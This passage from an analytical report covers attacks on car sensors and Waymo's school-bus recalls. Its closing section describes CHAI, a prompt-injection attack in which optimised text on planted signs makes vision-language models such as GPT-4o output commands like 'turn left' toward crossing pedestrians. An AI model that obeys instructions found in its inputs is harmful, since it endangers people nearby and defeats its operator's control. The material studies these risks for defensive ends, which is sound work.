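In *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*, Gahm, Haller and Kriesten (2026) examined the whole path from the sensor to the car's computer. They rated possible attacks by their potential damage and feasibility, a kind of assessment that carmakers in Europe must make by law. They then tried selected attacks on a laboratory demonstrator to check their ratings.

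Researchers found the data link between the sensor and the control unit easier to exploit than the little attention it received in earlier research suggests. With moderate effort, they could falsify measurements in a controlled way or make them disappear. Physical changes to the sensor's surroundings made the signal much worse, but the system still detected the object.

That second result looks milder than what Yan and colleagues reported with foam, perhaps because the sensors have improved or because the two teams changed the surroundings in different ways. The effect could still be more serious in a moving car than on a demonstrator, since a weaker signal could delay detection until the car is too close to stop.

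The two routes need different defences. A control unit could reject falsified messages if each sensor added a cryptographic code to its data, but the sensors are cheap parts and would need more computing power. The code would not help against a false echo, because the sensor would add a valid code to the wrong distance. An attacker has to reach the wiring to use the data link, while noise works from outside the car. In a public car park, the cable is probably the less practical target, even if it gives finer control.

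### Infrared light on signs

The simplest attack on a camera is to dazzle it. In the 2016 study, a bright LED aimed at a camera turned the entire image white. A laser blinded it for about three seconds and, at close range, damaged the sensor permanently. A white image is easy to recognise as a fault, but subtler attacks use differences between the camera and the human eye to corrupt the image while the driver notices little or nothing.

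People see light with wavelengths up to roughly 700 nanometres, but the silicon in a camera responds up to about 1,000. Infrared light can therefore brighten parts of a sign in the camera's image without changing how the sign looks to a driver. At NDSS in 2024, researchers described an attack that reflected an infrared laser off traffic signs.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that attacks that shone infrared light on a sign succeeded in over 90% of cases on average in almost every camera position. The researchers moved the camera half a metre to either side to imitate cars in different parts of a lane. The success rate fell at some longer distances because the lamp's reflection on the sign became more prominent. The researchers also drove past the sign, but at no more than 30 km/h.

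Headlights probably do little to wash out such a pattern, because regulations limit their light to about 22 lux at a distance of 9 metres and a height of 2 metres, where signs usually hang. Sunlight is thousands of times brighter and contains plenty of infrared, so the pattern should have much less effect by day.

Other researchers have tried to make the pattern changeable. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for using fixed patterns or continuous light and often needing powerful lasers. Its attack uses a rotating display of infrared lights that blend into a complete picture, like a sparkler swung in a circle. The attacker can change the picture or switch it on only when a particular car approaches. A police officer who inspected the sign later would find nothing on it, but the display has to be near the sign during the attack.

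The obvious defence is a filter that blocks infrared, which many cameras already have. Yan and colleagues aimed an infrared LED at their camera and saw no effect, which they attribute to its filter. But blocking infrared worsens vision at night, when some driver-assistance systems rely on infrared-sensitive cameras to detect things. This matters less for reading signs, because headlights make their reflective surfaces bright. A carmaker that uses one camera for both jobs has to choose between blocking infrared and seeing better at night, or pay for a second camera.

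An attacker can also use a car's own headlights. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous on a sign by day but cause a misreading when the headlights strike them at night. An infrared filter would not stop this attack, because the light is visible.

Software can look for traces of interference instead. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser attacks on cameras and lidar. Some attacks leave obvious marks that simple image filters and colour analysis can find, while fainter marks require checking the scene's geometry. The detector was over 90% accurate and fast enough to run in real time on a compact computer. But that accuracy may not be enough for a car. If the detector wrongly rejected only 1% of normal images from a camera that takes 30 a second, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds, unless the software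 waited for several suspicious images in a row.

### Flicker and the rows of an image

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. If a camera reads 1,080 rows in 20 milliseconds, it reads a sign 50 pixels high in slightly less than one millisecond. If the light on the sign goes out for a third of a millisecond, about 18 of those 50 rows come out dark, as long as each row's exposure is short enough. A person would see an evenly lit sign because the eye averages light over a much longer time.

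Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used this effect in *Invisible Perturbations* to draw stripes across objects in a camera's image. They controlled the flicker of LEDs so that the stripes made an image-classification network give the answer they chose in up to 84% of cases.

A road sign is harder to attack because the car is moving. The sign grows and shifts to other rows of the image as the car approaches, so stripes that cover the number in one frame may miss it in the next. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack designed to keep the false reading stable as the car passes. At its most successful, the attack made the network misread 94% of frames as the same wrong sign.

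Stable errors defeat a majority vote across frames, but a car with spatial memorization would still have some protection. If an approach gives the car five separate chances to store the true sign, and the attack succeeds in 94% of frames in each, Wang and colleagues' formula gives

$$0.94^5 \approx 0.73$$

so the car would miss the true sign on about three approaches in four. As before, the formula assumes that the chances are independent, and 94% is the maximum. It is still a far better result than most printed stickers achieved.

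Accidental flicker has a similar effect and may explain why the Tesla had trouble with LED signs in Thatcham's road test.

The most direct remedy is a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. Flicker can still make the whole sign brighter or darker, but it can't draw stripes on it. These sensors need extra circuitry in every pixel, so they cost more and tend to perform worse in dim light. A longer exposure would also blur the stripes, because each row would collect light from several flickers, but it would blur the signs too when the car is moving fast. A map helps with permanent speed limits, as it does against McAfee's tape, but not with temporary ones.

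### A flash between two exposures

Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). A short exposure keeps detail in bright areas, such as the sky beyond a tunnel, and a long one keeps detail in the shadows. The merging software is designed for light that stays the same while the pictures are taken.

One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Suppose a patch of road delivers 10 units of light per millisecond. The three exposures collect 8, 62.5 and 500 units, and the software divides each by its exposure time to get 10. If a flash adds 1,000 units during the long exposure only, that exposure gives 1,500 / 50 = 30, while the others still give 10. The software then has to combine conflicting measurements, and the result depends on whether and how its programmers handled that case.

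In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this with pulsed light, which they call FLASH. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the merging software or match the camera's timing exactly. In a dim room, the researchers placed the lamp 2 metres from each of seven cameras and compared the pulses with steady light and with flashes at random intervals.

The clearest result came from a Wyze home security camera. On the camera's brightness scale, the unlit scene had a median of 11.2. Steady light raised this to 68.2 and random flashes to 81.5, but the pulses lowered it to 9.0, making the picture darker than with no lamp. In all ten trials with the pulses, the camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would at night. It never did so under steady light or random flashes.

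Other cameras reacted differently. The table gives the share of frames in which the pulses at least halved the brightness of the picture:

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
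| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

The camera in the third row doesn't fit this explanation well, because it took single exposures, yet its picture darkened more often than those of most of the other cameras. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that strong light can disturb ordinary cameras too, but they point out that near-total darkening, a loss of at least 80%, was much rarer on this camera (1.0% and 6.3% of frames) than on the iPhone and the Wyze. Merged exposures probably explain the worst failures, but not every dark frame in the table.

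### The same pulses in front of a parked car

The team also tried FLASH on a car with a comma 3X, the device that runs the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The car was stationary outdoors, with the lamp 3 metres directly in front of the camera. The screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but it showed no path while the lamp was pulsing. The researchers did not observe what OpenPilot's network had detected, so the missing path could have come from perception, planning or just the display.

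In the recorded images, a traffic cone lost more than half its brightness in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame it lost about 91% of its contrast with the background. The speed-limit sign's median brightness doubled instead of falling, and glare and reflections in the lens damaged the picture. Domeke and colleagues didn't test whether any software still read the sign correctly.

The attack depends heavily on darkness and close range. In a simulation with a strong lamp 4 metres away, the picture lost 80% of its brightness at night but changed by only 3.5% during the day. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. On the real iPhone, 27 lux of ordinary light, roughly the level on a well-lit street, removed most of the effect.

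On a road, this leaves the attacker little time. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, and if it has spatial memorization, it would normally have stored the sign by then. In a dark garage, a car parking at 5 km/h takes seven seconds to cover the same distance. Its parking cameras, which Domeke and colleagues did not test, would be a better target than the sign camera if they merge exposures in the same way.

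Their proposed defence checks the exposures before merging them. If one is much brighter or darker than recent ones of the same kind, the software discards it and builds the picture from the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, the check found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%.

The test was easy because the researchers corrupted only the long exposure. Discarding that exposure also loses detail in the shadows, where a pedestrian at night is likely to be. Harmless changes such as oncoming headlights could trigger the check too. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, although faster code or a dedicated chip could shorten this.

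A carmaker might also vary the timing of the exposures at random. Domeke and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and it could disrupt software that expects frames at regular intervals. Another option is to buy sensors that record the bright and dark versions at the same time, which removes the gap between exposures that FLASH exploits. Shortening the long exposure is less attractive, because long exposures help the camera capture LED signs while they are lit.

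### Tape over the lens

An attacker who can touch the car has more options. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a "perspective-shift attack" that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. It requires putting a particular kind of tape over a camera or lidar sensor. Many vehicles have both on the outside, and Laskov notes that few owners check them for tape.

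The name suggests that the tape bends incoming light, so that objects appear in the wrong place. Assuming a shift of 2 degrees, an object 20 metres ahead would appear 70 cm to one side, and a post 3 metres away would appear 10 cm to one side, which is enough to scrape a bumper.

Such a shift would be harder to notice than ordinary dirt, because a sharp picture in the wrong place could pass a blockage check like the one in Tesla's Summon.

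A car could look for the shift by comparing sensors with overlapping views, or by checking whether a part of its own bodywork that is always in the picture, such as the edge of the bumper, has moved. The comparison fails if the attacker tapes both sensors in the same way, and the bodywork check works only if the tape covers that part of the view. Either check could also send owners to the workshop after a light knock has moved the camera slightly.

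This attack is less alarming than those that work from the roadside because the attacker has to touch the car. A person who can stick tape on a lens can also paint over it or let down the tyres. However, tape is worse in that the owner may drive off without noticing it.

### How strong is the evidence on parking cameras?

None of the light attacks above was tried on the surround-view cameras that a car uses to park. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on networks that produce a similar overhead view for ordinary driving. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a poster that looks like part of the road surface and makes these networks report an object where there is none. Its designers tested it both physically and on image files. Another attack, SABER, places specially designed objects in the surroundings and makes several of these networks less accurate, even as the camera's viewpoint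 changes.

Both results probably carry over to parking in principle, because ParkingWorld and other learned parking systems also turn camera images into a map seen from above. A false object on the ground could make a car reject a free space. But parking cameras have much wider lenses and are much closer to the ground they photograph, so a pattern designed for a driving camera would look quite different in their images. Somebody would have to design a new pattern and test it on a production car. The tests on four such cars are a reason not to assume it would work.

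That experiment has been done with ultrasonic sensors, and a Tesla hit obstacles in it. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on parking cameras. Stopping whenever either type of sensor detects an obstacle makes it harder to hide obstacles from the car, but it also makes the car easier to immobilise, because one false detection is enough.

Criminals do not appear to have taken much interest in attacking sensors so far. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security workshop, includes a talk by André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity. According to his summary, confirmed incidents are still mostly thefts and chip tuning, in which owners modify their car's software. Someone who jams a parking sensor gains very little compared with a car thief. Weimerskirch expects AI to make attacks cheaper and to draw attention to systems that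 were not worth attacking before. Investigators may also have trouble confirming an attack on a sensor, because a burst of noise or infrared light leaves no trace on the car.

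## Vehicles with no driver: valet parking and school-bus stop signs

When a car misreads a sign, its driver can brake, and a Summon user can let go of the button, though often too late. At Level 4, nobody is responsible for stepping in, so perception errors, and the attacks that cause them, seem to become more dangerous as automation rises.

Two Level 4 services provide evidence on whether that is true. At Stuttgart airport, sensors in the garage guided cars as they parked themselves. In Austin and Atlanta, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Nobody attacked either service, but both show what replaces the driver and how well it works.

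### A garage that guides the car

In November 2022, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a driverless parking system from Mercedes-Benz and the car-parts supplier Bosch for use in one garage, P6 at Stuttgart airport. Bosch calls it the world's first Level 4 parking function with official approval for commercial use. At first it worked only with certain versions of two luxury models, the S-Class and the EQS.

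APCOA's *World first* (2022) explains that drivers reserve and pay through the garage operator's app and enter without a ticket. In Bosch's plan, published in 2020, the driver then sends the car to its reserved space with a smartphone command. The car also returns by itself.

Mercedes-Benz (2022) states that the vehicle and the infrastructure take over the driving together. According to The Engineer's *Automated valet parking approved at Stuttgart Airport*, Bosch decided from the outset to make the garage intelligent. In their design, sensors in the building monitor the car's route and its surroundings. The car receives commands over a wireless link and carries them out with its own steering, motor and brakes. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops and continues only when the route is clear.

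A picture in Moran (2022), in *Driverless parking system approved for commercial use in Germany*, shows a Bosch stereo camera. Such a camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the shift between their images:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the lenses and $s$ the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 20 cm apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the software measures 19 instead, it places the object half a metre too far away. (These values are invented.)

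A stereo camera could in principle show that a phantom pedestrian, like the one that made a Tesla brake, is only a projection on the floor, because the image is at the same distance as the floor. A fixed camera also has an advantage over one on a moving car, because software can compare its picture with one of the same lane when empty.

Low speed helps too. Suppose a car travels at 5 km/h, the detection and the wireless command take half a second together, and the car brakes at 3 m/s². It then needs

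$$1.39 \times 0.5 + \frac{1.39^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 1 \text{ metre}$$

to stop. The garage can therefore afford to stop a car whenever it has any doubt, and the worst result is usually a short queue.

### What an attacker could reach

An attacker in this garage would gain little by putting tape on the car's own cameras, because the car is guided mostly by sensors in the building. Those sensors are in known places, and light can dazzle them as it can any camera. If several cover the same stretch of lane, the attacker has to fool all of them consistently to hide a person.

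The wireless link is a more unusual target. If someone jams it, commands no longer arrive and a well-designed system stops the car, which blocks the lane but does not cause a collision. A forged command could do more harm, so the car needs to check cryptographically that each command comes from the garage and is not a recording of an old one.

An intruder in the garage's computer could get past that check, because the computer signs its commands with a valid key. The intruder could also affect every moving car in the building, which a sticker or a lamp can't do. Cars that could still brake based on their own sensors would limit the damage. Moving perception into the building therefore makes the attacks in the earlier sections harder, but increases the importance of ordinary computer security.

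In November 2023, Mercedes-Benz extended the function to seven models, according to Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz readies seven models for highly automated and driverless parking* (2023). It is unclear whether the service still runs. Stuttgart Airport's *Find Parking* listed P6 among the garages open for booking in 2026 but did not mention driverless parking. The airport is planning a new P6, and Flughafen Stuttgart's *Neubau Smart Battery Park (SBP)* (2025) records a contract to design its facade. The new building would need new sensors and presumably a new approval.

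### Valet parking with the car's own sensors

The main weakness of Bosch's approach is that it requires equipment in every garage. Chinese companies have mostly put the sensors and software in the car instead. Huawei supplies several Chinese brands with software that lets the driver get out, for example near a lift, while the car looks for a space. Such a car can park in garages that have no special equipment, but it can't rely on ceiling cameras to detect a child behind a pillar.

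In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD announced that its parking function had reached Level 4. It also promised to pay for losses the function caused in China, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. "Level 4" is BYD's own description, not the result of an approval like the one in Stuttgart. The promise is still meaningful, because BYD loses money whenever the function fails to detect an obstacle and the car hits it.

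Attacks make such a promise harder to apply. A burst of ultrasonic noise leaves no trace, so BYD could seldom prove that someone had caused a collision deliberately. Paying anyway would give the company a financial reason to make the sensors harder to deceive, but refusing whenever it suspected an attack would leave owners with a risk they can't see or prevent.

### A stop sign on a hinge

An American school bus has a stop sign on a hinged arm on its left side. When children get on or off, the driver switches on flashing red lights and extends the arm. Other drivers must stop and wait, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children don't walk too close to the bus.

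A school bus's stop sign can appear wherever the bus stops and disappear half a minute later, so no map can list it. A robotaxi has to recognise the bus, detect whether its signals are active, and stay stopped until they turn off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 involving a Waymo car with no safety driver. The car approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, passed the crossing arm near children who were getting off, turned left and continued past the stop arm.

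Waymo said the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car continued along the left side of the bus, where the stop arm was. However, stopping halfway round would have blocked the road in front of the bus.

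NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on this one incident, which it had learned of from the media. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it highly likely that there had been others.

After the news from Atlanta, the school district in Austin searched its bus-camera recordings and found similar incidents. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that none of the bus drivers had told the district's police about a Waymo car. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was still crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

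Human drivers received nearly all of the district's citations for illegally passing school buses. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, of which Waymo's 19 are about 0.3%. Whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered, and for its rules on when a car or a remote worker may decide to pass a bus.

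### Recognising the bus was not enough

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, after all of them had already received the new software. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was not a misread sign.

Waymo designs its cars to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

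These cars had recognised enough to slow down or stop, so better sign recognition would not have helped. The planner weighted a good rule, "don't block a bus", above a more important one. The fault arose after perception, as in the parking failures that Bu and colleagues provoked in a simulator.

On a street, unlike in a garage, a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause a queue across a junction, so engineers have to program conditions under which a driverless car starts moving again. Any of these conditions can also make the car move when it should stay stopped. A person in the driver's seat would have noticed the car pulling away from a bus with flashing lights and could have braked.

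The faulty predictions can't account for all the violations. The software reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, but Austin's count starts in August, in the first week of the school year. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's nine cases go back to May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

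### After the software change

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, after which its cars no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over waiting for a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the updates were in place.

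Waymo also tested two of its cars with real school buses. A school-transport official provided seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, according to a School Transportation News article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. Two or three more violations occurred after the test.

The best-documented case happened in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road.

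The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, more than 1,500 km away, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

The software's caution was justified here, but the worker gave the wrong answer. NTSB has not yet determined why. A small or delayed picture, a badly placed camera or haste could each explain the error. The five drivers who passed the same bus show that having a person in the car does not guarantee it will stop either.

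By March 2026, the Austin district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Austin's tickets alone can't account for that majority, because at least 14 of the 25 came before the correction, if the five incidents reported for November were among the first 19. NHTSA must therefore know of many later cases from other places or from Waymo itself.

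Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus, but several months of school without a citation are still decent evidence that something improved.

### Does less supervision mean more danger?

The argument that perception security matters more at higher levels of automation has three premises, which are not equally strong: no driver corrects the model's errors, the car acts directly on what the model reads, and the same model runs in a whole fleet.

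Removing the driver matters, but how much depends on how good the driver would have been. Many Summon users did not stop their cars in time, even though supervising was their only task. If Level 2 drivers mostly look at their phones, removing them changes less than the argument implies.

A robotaxi acts on what it perceives, and a car with a driver can too, as the Tesla did in McAfee's test. This is a reason for caution about any function that acts on a sign, whatever its level of automation.

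Waymo's recalls support the premise about fleets. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with chains and gates, involving software that the whole fleet ran before November 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* covers driving at speed in freeway construction zones.

Private cars also share software, and NHTSA's Summon investigation covered more than 800 times as many vehicles as Waymo's school-bus recall. A robotaxi fleet differs in that its cars are concentrated in a few cities, so many of them may pass the same altered sign in one day.

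A shared model also lets an attacker test several patterns on one car and then use a successful one on all the others. Without testing, a pattern with, say, a one-in-five chance of fooling an unknown network would usually fail. Testing is easier with a private car, which anybody can rent and take to an empty car park, than with a Waymo vehicle, because Waymo owns its fleet and can review what the sensors recorded after a strange manoeuvre.

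### What takes the driver's place

Robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar and radar cannot detect whether a red light is flashing, but lidar can detect the shape of an extended stop arm, and both can detect a child in the road regardless of the sign reader's output. Waymo states in the recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses, and that the fault caused no collisions.

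On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which removed almost nine-tenths of its kinetic energy. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Although no stop arm was involved, the incident shows that a second line of defence, in this case braking, can reduce harm even when it doesn't prevent a collision.

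A detailed map lets the car stop at a permanent stop sign even if someone has hidden it. As with speed limits, the map helps little with temporary signs, and it doesn't help with a school bus's stop sign or a police officer's hand signal.

Remote staff can resolve doubtful cases if the software flags them, as it did on 12 January. However, an adversarial example often makes a network give the wrong answer with high confidence, so the car does not request help. Infrared light that corrupts the camera image may also mislead a remote worker, who has no other view of the street.

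An operator can also decide where and when its cars drive. The Austin district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students use the buses, which would have removed most of the risk without any new software. The January incident happened within those hours. Waymo reacted faster on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars came to a flooded road that it could not cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, Waymo made operational changes for both generations of its system the same day.

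### Harm as a product

The two sides of the argument are easier to compare if the path from attack to harm is split into four steps:

$$P(\text{harm}) = a \times m \times u \times h$$

Here $a$ is the probability that a car meets an altered sign on a given pass, and $m$ is the probability that perception misreads it. $u$ is the probability that no driver, map, other sensor or remote worker corrects the error in time, and $h$ is the probability that an uncorrected error hurts somebody. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

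This example uses invented numbers to compare a supervised car that acts on stop signs with a driverless one, first at a permanent sign and then at a sign that isn't on any map.

| Factor | Supervised car | Driverless car, sign on the map | Driverless car, sign on no map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, car meets an altered sign | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $m$, perception misreads it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
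| $u$, nothing corrects the error | 10% | 1% | 80% |
| $h$, harm follows | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm per pass | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 12.5 million |

The driverless car is ten times safer than the supervised one at the first sign but eight times more dangerous at the second. Its level of automation is the same in both columns, and only $u$ differs. If the supervising driver is distracted and misses half of the errors instead of a tenth, the supervised car's rate of harm rises to 1 in 20 million passes, and much of the difference at the unmapped sign disappears.

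$u$ determines the result partly because the table holds the other factors constant, though they could differ too. Measured values of $m$ vary widely, from hiding attacks that mostly failed on four production cars to false signs that appeared on two commercial systems in 97% of passes. But the same attack on the same camera would have a similar effect with or without a driver, so $m$ affects the size of the risk more than the comparison.

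The chance of harm, $h$, may be lower for the driverless car. If its lidar and emergency braking cut $h$ from 5% to 1%, the risk at the unmapped sign falls to 1 in 62.5 million, still slightly higher than for the supervised car with an attentive driver. The supervised car would lose that advantage if its driver were distracted.

The least certain factor is $a$, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. Nobody has a good estimate of it, and since confirmed attacks on sensors are so rare, it may be far smaller than 1 in 100,000. If it is equally small for both kinds of car, the comparison doesn't change. But a person who resents robotaxis may target them, and an attacker who understands the system will choose an unmapped sign. If attackers were ten times as likely to target driverless cars, the driverless car would lose its advantage at the mapped sign and be 80 times as dangerous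 as the supervised car at the unmapped one.

For a fleet, the risk also depends on how many times its cars pass the sign before somebody intervenes. With the table's values, an altered sign that is on no map has a 0.8% chance of causing harm each time a driverless car passes it. If 50 robotaxis pass it every day, the expected number of harmful events is 0.4 a day, or nearly three a week. Because the cars share a model, nearly all of them may misread the sign, or none may. An operator that notices the problem after the first wrong manoeuvre can keep the whole fleet away from that street within hours. In the school-bus case, Waymo finished its software update eight weeks after the first event that it later linked to the fault.

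## Signs that give orders to models that read text

An ordinary sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list. A network trained on the German benchmark of 2011 has 43 possible answers, so it may mistake a 30 sign for an 80, but it can never output "turn left at the next junction".

A vision-language model, which takes in images and a written prompt and produces text, has no such list and can read almost any words in view. This helps with signs no programmer anticipated, but it also allows a new kind of attack, in which the model reads a planted sign correctly and then treats the words as an instruction.

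### Reading a sign and obeying it

Parking rules are a good example of the benefit of models that read text. In Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a user asks a model whether a driver can park in a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 pm, and the model outputs that the driver may stay for up to an hour. A classifier would need a separate class for every combination of days, hours and exceptions.

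Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model with the formula

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ converts the image $I$ into lists of numbers, $f_t$ does the same with the operator's written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ combines the two to produce the text $y$. The language model therefore receives the words on a sign and the words in the prompt as the same kind of data, and nothing in the formula marks which words came from the operator.

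Attackers already place instructions in text that chatbots read, which is called prompt injection. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), people previously thought of it as a purely digital problem. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out that vision-language models can also follow instructions written inside an image.

Stickers and other pixel-level attacks make a network misread a scene. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, stresses that a planted instruction can succeed even when the camera and the text recognition both work perfectly. The mistake is to let words in the scene control the robot's actions. The Tesla that stopped for a stop sign in an advertisement made a similar mistake, but an attacker could have exploited it only with signs that its network had learned.

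### Searching for the words and the colours

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. Burbano and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or inspect the model's weights but knows the operator's prompt and can send the model test pictures.

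The search begins with the wording. A second language model proposes short commands, and a program inserts each one into several pictures and records how the target model responds. The results go back to the second model, which uses them to propose better phrases. The program then searches for the best combination of phrase and colours by trying many at random, keeping the most successful and trying more like them. It maximises

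$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the phrase and its appearance, $g$ puts the sign into picture $I_i$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum simply counts the pictures on which the attack works. As in the sticker attack on stop signs, this favours a sign that works in many views.

The wording matters more than the colours. In one comparison, the attacker wanted OpenAI's GPT-4o to let a car proceed. Randomly chosen phrases in optimised colours succeeded in 58% of cases, and optimised phrases in plain colours succeeded in 66%. Optimising both together raised the rate to 84%.

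Keeping the model's weights secret seems to offer little protection. The attack on InternVL, a freely available model, worked about as well without access to the weights as with full access. A secret prompt and a limit on test queries might protect a car better, because the search relies on knowing the prompt and querying the model repeatedly.

### What the 81.8% counts

For driving, the team used DriveLM, a research system that gives a vision-language model six pictures, three facing forwards and three backwards. The model answers a series of questions about what is in the scene, what may happen next, and finally what the vehicle should do. The team took the pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings, and chose scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision.

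Because the models don't always give the same answer, the team ran each unaltered scene 11 times and took the most common action as the normal one. An attack counted as a success if the model output the action the attacker had chosen. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 81.8% of the time on the pictures used in the search and 81.9% of the time on other pictures, so the signs did not depend on details of particular scenes.

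The team also tested a small robot car with a second one blocking its way. The model's correct output was "stop", but the attacker wanted the car to drive on. The team printed the sign on paper and placed it either on the second car or off to the side, in different lighting.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
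| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL's results overstate the sign's effect. On the new street pictures, the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave that answer without a sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its errors. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads signs better may also be easier to hijack.

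The robot-car figures show that a printed sign still works in poor light and through a real camera. But the team tested with photographs taken from the robot's position, so the percentages appear to count commands rather than collisions.

### Braking for pedestrians, then turning left

In one DriveLM scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. Without a planted sign, GPT-4o outputs that the car should brake because of the traffic signal and the risk of hitting pedestrians or other vehicles. With the sign in view, it outputs "turn left" and the explanation that the traffic signal and road markings indicate a left turn. Turning left would take the car towards people who are still crossing.

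The model still identifies the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals in its answers to DriveLM's other questions. The error therefore lies in how the model weighs what it has detected, and a better pedestrian detector would not have prevented it.

GPT-4o, the robot car's model, contradicted itself even more plainly. It wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Such explanations show that information about the hazard was available to the model, although they are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

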